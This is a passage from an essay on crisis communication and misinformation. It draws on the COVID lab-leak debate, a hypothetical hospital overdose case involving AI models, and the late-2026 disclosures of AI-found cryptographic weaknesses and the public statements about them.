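Early responses to the hypothesis that COVID-19 came from a laboratory show how an open question can be treated as a false claim. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. Peter Daszak, who organised it, led a group that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory under suspicion. The signatories declared no competing interests, and the journal did not publish a fuller disclosure until June 2021. In March 2020, five scientists wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they did not believe any laboratory-based scenario was plausible.

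In February 2021, Facebook began removing claims that the COVID-19 virus was man-made. The next month Tedros, WHO's director-general, said that all hypotheses remained open, although an international team convened by WHO had just called a laboratory incident extremely unlikely. In May, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that a laboratory accident and natural spillover both remained viable explanations. Facebook dropped its rule later that month.

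The question is still open. WHO's advisory group reported in June 2025 that the weight of available evidence pointed to spillover from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared information the group had asked for. The scientists who dismissed the laboratory hypothesis in 2020 may turn out to be right about the origin, but they were wrong to present the matter as settled.

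Part of the problem was that people used one name for several claims. "China built a bioweapon", "scientists engineered the virus" and "a researcher caught a natural virus in the laboratory" need different evidence, and evidence against the bioweapon claim does little to rule out an accident. People also had decent motives for speaking out, since some of the wilder versions fed harassment of Chinese scientists and of Asian people elsewhere. They could have condemned the harassment and rejected the bioweapon claim while leaving open the possibility of an accident.

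An AI company could easily bundle claims in the same way. If one person posts that B sabotaged the assistant and another posts that B's model misplaces decimal points, B could truthfully announce that "allegations about our model's role are false", meaning only the sabotage claim. The hospital's log should list the two claims separately, each with its own status.

### When a company calls a report misinformation

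On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues in a private chat about seven cases of SARS. Police made him sign a reprimand for spreading untrue statements. The disease was not SARS, but a closely related virus caused it, and his advice to be careful was sound. Li died of COVID-19 in February 2020, and the police withdrew the reprimand the following month.

The nurse's case is similar. She named the wrong company but was right that patients were in danger. Anyone who classifies her post as "misinformation" because of that error will miss her warning about patients.

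A company has more opportunity than most health authorities to make that mistake, and more to gain from it. The company is a party to the dispute, holds the records that would settle it, and may employ the person making the claim or have a contract with her employer. It can call her report misinformation and prevent anyone from checking for a year. Exit agreements can also keep former staff quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI's agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of vested equity if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported them, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed.

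Legal protection is patchy. California's SB 53 protects some employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but a nurse who reports dosing errors would have to rely on other laws. The hospital can add some protection of its own:

- No company or department may decide the status of a claim about its own product or conduct. The outside investigators decide.
- Staff split each report into separate claims, and give each a status.
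- A claim stays open until someone has checked the records, however unlikely it sounds.
- A public correction deals with the claim and leaves out the person who made it.

These rules cost B something, because false accusations will stay open for longer. B can shorten the wait by handing over its logs.

### Measuring the response

The hospital should choose its measures before it knows the results, and ask someone outside the press office to score them. The figures here are invented:

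| Measure | How to count it | Result | What would make it misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | Share of the different questions in the log that received a usable answer within 24 hours | 34 of 40 | Counting "we are investigating" as an answer |
| Time to correction | Hours between having the evidence that a claim was false and publishing the correction | 3 hours for the claim about A; 10 hours for the hospital's own count of six | Starting the clock when the press office heard about it |
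| Unsafe actions avoided | Refusals of doses that a pharmacist had confirmed were correct, and hurried switches to another model | Refusals fell from 11 to 5; neither hospital switched | Crediting the response with every improvement |
| Later accuracy | Share of factual sentences in the early statements that the final investigation supports | 27 of 28 | Ignoring facts the hospital knew and left out |

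The hospital's time to correction was three times as long for its own mistake as for the nurse's, which is worth discussing at a meeting. The team should also check who saw each correction, because a prompt correction is of little use to patients if nobody on the ward reads it. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* notes that fact-checks on social media often miss the people most vulnerable to false claims.

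Refusals need careful handling. A patient who refused a tenfold overdose did the right thing, so only refusals of correct doses count as unsafe. They might also have fallen without any response. Pharmacists check every dose from the start, but they can explain this at the bedside on only one ward at a time, which gives the hospital a rough comparison. Suppose refusals fall from six to one on the ward they visit first, and from five to four on the other ward before they get there. The estimated effect is:

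(6 − 1) − (5 − 4) = 4 fewer refusals

Four is a small number, and the wards may differ in other ways, so this only suggests that the response worked. It is still better evidence than the full drop of six, some of which may have happened anyway.

Later accuracy is the easiest measure to game, since a statement with no facts in it can't be wrong, so it should be reported alongside the number of questions answered. The scorer should also check whether anyone in the hospital knew the answer at the time of each "we do not know". A perfect accuracy score would mean little if managers had known about the disabled warning on the first day and withheld it from the first two statements.

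### Why restored trust isn't enough

Many organisations would rather measure trust because they fear losing it. A survey might show that 80% of patients trusted the hospital before the overdoses, 55% in the following week and 78% three months later. The hospital could achieve that recovery in trust by fixing its procedures, by hiding the worst facts or by waiting until people forgot. A survey in April 2020 might have found high trust in WHO's statements about airborne spread, which were falsely certain.

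The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that the aim should be well-placed trust, not simply more trust. The hospital can test for something close to this by asking patients to judge a mix of true and false statements about the overdoses, including some true ones that embarrass the hospital. If patients reject the false claim "A's model handled the requests" and accept the true one "the hospital had switched off a warning", they have understood what happened. If they reject both, they have learned from the campaign to disbelieve bad news about the hospital.

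Trust should sometimes fall. If the investigators conclude that the warning would have stopped all five overdoses, patients have good reason to trust the hospital's dosing less until managers can show that nobody will switch the warning off again.

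## A worked case: the encryption warnings of November and December 2026

People who followed the encryption warnings of late 2026 couldn't check who was right, the way the hospital can once it has its records, because the companies and governments involved kept the main evidence secret. In little more than a week, the public heard that AI had broken the internet's encryption, that it hadn't, that the threat was significant, and that it wasn't immediate. Much of the confusion arose because people treated two different discoveries as one.

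### The two discoveries

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact set up a secret key, and lets one check that the other is genuine. Much of the web still relies on two older kinds, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Each depends on a calculation that is easy to do, but no one has published a practical way to reverse it with an ordinary computer. A large enough quantum computer could reverse both.

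The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore standardised replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Certain points in these grids are extremely hard to find.

| | Lattice results | Unpublished weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
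| What they concern | The mathematics behind some of the new standards | Some of the cryptography already in use |
| What outsiders can check | The papers, public since 30 November | Nothing, unless someone briefs them |
| Practical effect | None at present | No immediate threat, according to the companies and the US and British governments |
| Sensible response | Continue the switch to the new standards, and keep studying them | Speed up the switch |

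A bank that confused the two might delay moving to the new standards because of the lattice results, when the unpublished weaknesses are a reason to hurry. The government's advice would also look absurd to the bank, because officials would seem to be urging it towards the systems that Anthropic had just attacked.

### Late November: the rumours

The case began with rumours that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, as described in *The world is not ending*, a report for Axios (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). P versus NP is the question of whether every puzzle whose answer is quick to check is also quick to solve. A fast, practical method for solving all such puzzles would defeat most encryption, but a proof that one exists wouldn't necessarily provide it.

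Another rumour was that a laboratory had an algorithm that could crack RSA. Tangermann (2026) wrote on 3 December, in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, that no AI company had publicly announced such a breakthrough. His own site, Futurism, had earlier run a headline about an "apocalyptic" vulnerability at a top AI laboratory and a warning from Germany's cybersecurity agency that RSA might have been cracked.

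Three claims would each need different evidence: that AI had solved P versus NP, that it had cracked RSA, and that it had found a weakness in something people use. The public had almost no evidence for any of them at the time, so a careful listener would have recorded all three as unresolved, including the third, which turned out to be true.

Several outside cryptographers already knew about Anthropic's lattice results, which the company had shared with them on 16 November. Anthropic and OpenAI later said they had found the other weaknesses "in recent months". The rumours may have started with a leak about either discovery, or with guesswork about what AI would do next.

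### 30 November: the lattice papers

Anthropic published its lattice papers on 30 November. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. The assessment explains that the most prominent result is a new quantum attack on module lattices, the structured kind used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack needs a large quantum computer and, against the current versions of those standards, vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach.

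The attack still matters because of how its cost grows. Suppose, with invented formulas, that the old attack takes 2^n steps on a system of size n, and the new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³):

| Size n | Old attack | New attack | Which is faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 steps | 2^512 steps | The old one, by a huge margin |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 steps | 2^1,000 steps | The new one |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 steps | 2^1,728 steps | The new one, by a huge margin |

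At the smallest size, the new attack is useless. But making the system bigger adds much less security than expected, because the computation the attack needs grows slowly with size. For this reason, CIRG calls the significance of Anthropic's result "asymptotic". It expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and says the key question is whether improvements will reduce the computation needed to break systems that people actually use.

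This is a very good first statement. In it, the panel explains what the attack does and doesn't affect, gives the main open question, and tells organisations to continue the transition, choose the highest security level they can support and design systems so that they can replace a broken part quickly. Some panel members had had the results for two weeks, and other cryptographers could check the papers. The panel also included the good news that Anthropic's other findings strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

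Early coverage was mostly calm and accurate. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reported that evening that Anthropic saw no real-world risk to today's security from the work. The next day Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, organized a guide for the security firm Trail of Bits around questions such as "My system uses ML-KEM, ML-DSA, or FN-DSA. What should I do?" For a social listening team, a guide like this is an excellent way to fill an information void.

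But the public had been asking whether AI had broken the encryption in use now, and the papers did not address this. Tangermann recalls that Anthropic's announcement seemed to end days of speculation about RSA. Basis Desk's *Anthropic Lattice Cryptanalysis* (2026), an AI-generated article on a cryptocurrency site, claimed that the findings disproved the market rumours. They couldn't have, because showing that one attack on lattices is impractical provides no evidence about whether somebody has a different attack on RSA or elliptic curves.

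Anthropic very probably knew this when it published, since US agencies announced two days later that AI companies had already disclosed discoveries about cryptography in use. Its reassurance about the lattice papers was true, but people who had spent the week worrying about RSA could easily take it as reassurance about RSA too, much as reporters took Cruise's accurate account of the first collision as the whole story. Anthropic may not have had permission to say more. It could still have said that the papers didn't settle the rumours about RSA, though that alone might have started a panic.

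### 2 December: the warning

On Wednesday 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, the US government's most sensitive networks, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA said in a press release that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". It called these discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, a "significant threat".

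On the same day, NSA issued a second statement with the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The three agencies confirmed that the discoveries affected some cryptography in use but, after consulting the companies, judged that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

The two statements are compatible, because a threat can be significant without being immediate, and the first statement included future quantum computers in the threat. But the NSA signed both on the same day without explaining how they were consistent. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile them. Both statements also used "SI", short for Super Intelligence, which is an odd term to use when addressing a nervous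 public.

Reporters soon confused the statements with one another. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) made a harmless slip, attributing the NSA's phrase about systems "currently in use" to the three agencies, whose wording was slightly different. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) contains a more serious confusion, linking the NSA's push to the lattice papers that Anthropic had published on Monday. The three-agency statement didn't mention the papers, so reporters had to guess, and the lattice discovery was the only one they could read about.

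A few hours later, according to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries*, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's advice and urged organisations to adopt NIST's new standards "as soon as possible". Simons (2026), in *US govt and AI companies just sounded the alarm on security systems*, found it remarkable that their statement didn't mention any threat. It's hard to imagine eight hospitals jointly urging everyone to check insulin doses tonight without mentioning an overdose.

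Existing deadlines were good reason to hurry, even without a new discovery. Otto points out that new purchases for national security systems would have to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January, and that an executive order had already moved the federal deadline for the whole transition from 2035 to 2030. Someone who knew this could reasonably have read the NSA's release as a routine push with an unusual paragraph in it. But Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who has worked on cryptography, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

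The British message was the most proportionate that day, and the only one to separate those who needed to hurry from those who didn't. Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up. For most users and systems, he advised improving general security and taking "a measured approach" to the switch.

### 3 December: from "impact" to "broken"

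Tangermann's headline the next day was that the NSA "Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols" and that it "Tells Everyone to Drop Compromised Systems". Almost every part of this is stronger than the press release:

| In the NSA's release | In the headline | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries "impact the security of" systems | AI labs have "broken" them | An effect of unknown size became a complete failure |
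| "Some cryptographic systems" | "Major encryption protocols" | An unnamed set became the most important ones |
| Owners, operators and vendors of national security systems | "Everyone" | Advice for a few networks became advice for the public |
| Accelerate a planned transition | "Drop compromised systems" | A migration became an evacuation |

The article was more careful than its headline. It said the NSA had not ruled out discoveries unrelated to quantum computers, and it included more reassuring comments from Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince.

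"Broken" is a misleading word here. Cryptographers may call a system broken when somebody finds an attack that takes less computing power than its designers promised, even if nobody has enough to carry it out. Most people think it means that criminals can read their messages. The headline may turn out to be right in the cryptographers' sense about some widely used system, but the NSA hadn't said so.

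Some of the reassurance was also too strong. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported experts' view that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That was true of the public evidence, but the companies were withholding the relevant evidence.

People who had been briefed, or knew someone who had, began to fill the gap. Christopher Soghoian, who writes about privacy and security, collected their comments. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, lists four:

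- Prince said that Cloudflare had been briefed and that the matter was serious, and advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected.
- Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said people were reading too much into the advisories, and called the issue a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency.
- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptographic library, looked at which algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out. He inferred that the secret might be an attack by ordinary computers on 256-bit elliptic curves.
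- Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, said a reliable source had told him that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", and warned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people.

Valsorda's and Schneier's statements may support each other, but Schneier's source could have been repeating Valsorda's inference or somebody else's. Unless a listening team knows where the source got the information, it should log the P-256 claim as open, with two possibly related sources.

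Prince was well informed, but he also had a financial interest. His company sells network security, and its shares rose by more than 10%, according to Tangermann. This doesn't make his warning false, and he also said that the researchers had behaved responsibly and that there was time before any techniques came out. But readers couldn't tell whether he advised assuming that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected because he knew they were or because he thought it prudent.

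NIST, which sets the US government's civilian cryptography standards, issued its statement late that day. According to Soghoian, NIST said it had assessed the research Anthropic had reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to move to them faster and promised a revised timetable for retiring older algorithms "soon". Soghoian observes that the research NIST assessed appears to be the published lattice work, so the statement did not answer the more urgent question. NIST also didn't link to the statement from its home page or news pages, which was a poor way to reassure people.

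The clearest confirmation came from Britain's NCSC, which the NSA had briefed. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC also said the discovery concerned other algorithms currently in use and posed no immediate threat. These statements gave the public more information than the American ones had, without giving an attacker a method. They also came from an agency that neither owned the models nor issued the original warning, though it depended on the NSA for its information.

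### 5 December: the joint statement

On Saturday the two companies explained which discovery the government had meant. In a joint statement that both posted (Anthropic, 2026), they said their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, weren't an immediate threat to the public, and had nothing to do with the lattice papers.

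The companies also said they had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and wouldn't publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. This commitment is more persuasive than stronger wording would be, because it's expensive and outsiders can check whether the companies keep it.

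The White House shared the statement, and an unnamed US official told Caputo and colleagues more bluntly, "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food." The reassurance about bank accounts answered a question people had, but the mention of hoarding could make people who hadn't thought of it wonder why an official had. Still, the official at least talked about what ordinary people should do, which almost nobody else had.

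In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) took the statement as a strong sign that a cryptographic apocalypse was not imminent. But the statement didn't name the affected algorithms, so it neither confirmed nor ruled out the guesses about P-256.

### Judging the statements

By the standards for a good holding statement, the official messages were best at telling organisations what to do and worst at saying when more information would come:

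| Statement | Did it say what was unknown or withheld? | What to do | When more would come | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRG, 30 November | Yes, including whether better attacks would matter in practice | Clear advice for organisations | Called its assessment "initial" | High; experts, with papers anyone could check |
| NSA, 2 December | No; left the systems unnamed without saying why | Clear steps for sensitive networks | No date | Expert and informed, but distrusted by many cryptographers |
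| Three US agencies, 2 December | Gave a "current assessment", without naming the systems | Asked industry to upgrade quickly | Promised more contact with companies | Informed, but promoted American AI in the same text |
| NIST, 3 December | Was reassessing older standards, but didn't seem to address the secret findings | Accelerate, starting with critical systems | A new timetable "soon" | The natural authority on civilian standards |
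| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | Partly; withheld methods and dates | Follow the NSA's steps | No date | Best informed, but speaking about their own discovery |

In their joint statement, the companies said they were withholding their methods and the dates. They also withheld the names of the algorithms, which is what most people wanted to know, but they didn't say so, and the omission is easy to miss. They also didn't say when they would reconsider, though a single sentence could have covered both points.

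The NSA is an awkward messenger because its job includes both protecting American communications and spying on foreign ones, so an undisclosed weakness can be useful to it. Soghoian writes that much of the cryptographic community sees the agency as a malicious actor, but that it was still the most useful source of technical information that week. He wants cryptographers to be briefed and allowed to talk, with NIST speaking for the government. That would fit WHO's advice to use messengers the audience already trusts.

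Soghoian later added a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for any that continued, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings. If the report is correct, the NSA had influence over what the companies could say, so readers should be slower to blame the companies for everything they left out and slower to treat them and the NSA as independent sources.

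### What secrecy protected

The case for withholding the methods is very strong. Once an attack is public nobody can withdraw it, and replacing cryptography takes a long time. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew exactly what was wrong and were well funded, expected the work to take until 2027. The NSA warned that some devices have built-in cryptography that is difficult or impossible to update, so their owners may have to replace the hardware. Publishing a working attack in December would have left those owners exposed for years.

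Withholding the names is harder to judge. Two laboratories found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could, and a name would tell it where to point its models. The companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". But by the time the companies spoke, Valsorda and Schneier had already publicly suggested 256-bit elliptic curves. Withholding the name protected much less than before if they were right, and if they were wrong, some engineers were probably rushing to replace elliptic curves when something else should have come first.

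Secrecy also does more harm the longer it lasts. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. Suppose a hospital sends patients' records through two systems, one using RSA and the other elliptic curves, and can replace only one this month. If it replaces the sound one, another month of records goes out under the weak one, and somebody may store them until an attack becomes available. "Replace everything quickly" is safe advice, but the hospital can't use it to decide which system to replace first.

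Soghoian fears a repeat of the Y2K upgrade, the effort to fix computers before the year 2000, but rushed and without the years of planning and testing. A botched migration could take down important systems before any attack occurs.

The companies defended their decision to look for weaknesses by arguing that finding them early gives defenders time, and that systems earn trust by surviving attempts to break them. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good argument for doing the research, but it doesn't settle how much to tell the people whose systems are at risk.

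Some of the information void served no security purpose at all. On 2 December the government had already told the world that AI companies had found something wrong with cryptography in use, and that the remedy was to adopt the new standards. Any competent adversary could infer that the secret concerned the older systems. Telling everyone else that the lattice papers were a separate matter would have given away next to nothing, yet this sentence took three more days. The companies could have published something like this on the Wednesday:

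> Our two companies have separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet now. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results that Anthropic published on Monday and do not affect the new post-quantum standards. We have told the US government. We do not think there is an immediate threat to the public. We are not naming the affected systems, because that could help someone find the weaknesses before they can be fixed. If you run computer systems, please start on the steps that the NSA published today. If you only use them, install updates as usual. You do not need to move your money because of this. We will publish an update at noon on Friday and say then whether we can name the systems.

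This would still have frightened some people, and the government might have refused to approve it, but it would have given reporters much less reason to connect the warning with lattices.

An independent panel could have narrowed the information void further. CIRG's members had advance access to the lattice results, and a few of them could have examined the secret findings on similar terms. They might then have reported whether the weaknesses were real, how urgent the danger was and whether withholding the names was reasonable. The British agency's brief confirmation did some of this. But as Soghoian understands it, the people who know are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access if they speak, so a frank minority opinion is unlikely.

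### Bitcoin's fall

Bitcoin relies on elliptic curves to prove that a coin's owner has authorised a payment, so its price attracted a lot of attention. Basis Desk listed it at $60,587 on 1 December, and The Rupture Brief put it at about $43,300 on 5 December. On these figures, the price fell by more than a quarter in four days. Both sources are minor websites, but Caputo and colleagues also report that cryptocurrencies "plunged".

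Technology shares had already been through a sharp sell-off, which Tangermann links partly to a scandal around the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. An index of cryptocurrency traders' mood on Basis Desk's page stood at 12, or "Extreme Fear", on 1 December, the day before the NSA's warning. The confusing statements may therefore not explain all of the selling. Some investors may have sold because of the warning, some because of the earlier sell-off, and some because other people were selling.

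Selling wouldn't prove that anyone had misunderstood, either. If the secret weakness does affect Bitcoin's elliptic curve, a cautious owner had a good reason to sell, and a perfectly worded statement might have pushed the price down faster. Price alone can't measure how well anyone communicated, so to separate these explanations, an analyst would need to compare prices just before and after each statement and check whether similar assets that don't depend on elliptic curves also fell.

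Anthropic's financial interests are relevant to judging it as a source. It had gone public only weeks before, and Tangermann reports that its shares rose more than 5% to a record in early trading on 3 December. Being associated with a dangerous discovery didn't obviously hurt the company, though it still had good reasons to support the government's warning.

### HAWK: an easier disclosure

Anthropic had handled an earlier discovery much more openly. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which it published on 28 July 2026, describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate to become a NIST standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, with occasional human guidance, for roughly $100,000.

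The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, it cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Attacks on the larger versions remained impractical.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and agreed with them on how to disclose it. In July it published a full paper with code that runs the attack, and a notice went to NIST's public mailing list at the same time. It also consulted academics to confirm its findings. The post said near the top that "no production software will have to change as a result", which is what engineers would want to know first.

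Anyone with the right skills could test this claim by running the code against a key, which is far quicker than reading a proof. In the same post, Anthropic described an impractical attack on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Two Anthropic researchers who weren't experts in cryptography needed nearly a month to become confident in that attack. In December, outsiders had no code to run and no proof to read.

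HAWK was an easy case because nobody depended on it, so Anthropic could publish everything without endangering users. Its success in July shows that the company could write a clear notice when it was free to, but not that full openness would have been wise in December. In the July post, Anthropic also suggested that researchers consider a harder question, which was what to do if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world impact. It called for academia, government and industry to help answer it. Four months later, the public still hadn't seen an agreed answer.

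### What the case can't show

The episode tests how people communicate about a danger rather than an injury. Nobody had died, and no known victim's family needed an explanation. The question was whether a mathematical weakness existed, so investigators didn't have to decide whether a model, a faulty connection or a tired doctor had caused harm. "No immediate threat" would mean something very different if somebody had already used the weakness to empty a bank account.

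The developers also confirmed the main fact. Their confirmation is weaker evidence than company B's admission of a fatal dose would be, because saying that an unreleased model found a flaw human experts had missed for decades is partly a boast. The claim therefore needs more outside confirmation, and the public got only a little, from governments.

There is also no good record of how the messages affected people's behaviour. Headlines and share prices are easy to find, but they don't show how many organisations postponed the switch because they thought the new standards had failed, or how many broke something by rushing. Researchers could still find out by asking the organisations.

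Finally, Anthropic and OpenAI had unusually good reasons to agree. Each had found weaknesses and reported them to the same government, and neither could gain much by blaming the other for a flaw that had always existed. Their joint statement is therefore weak evidence that rivals will cooperate after an accident. In the hospital case, before deciding whether to sign anything, both companies will know from the records whose model handled the fatal request.
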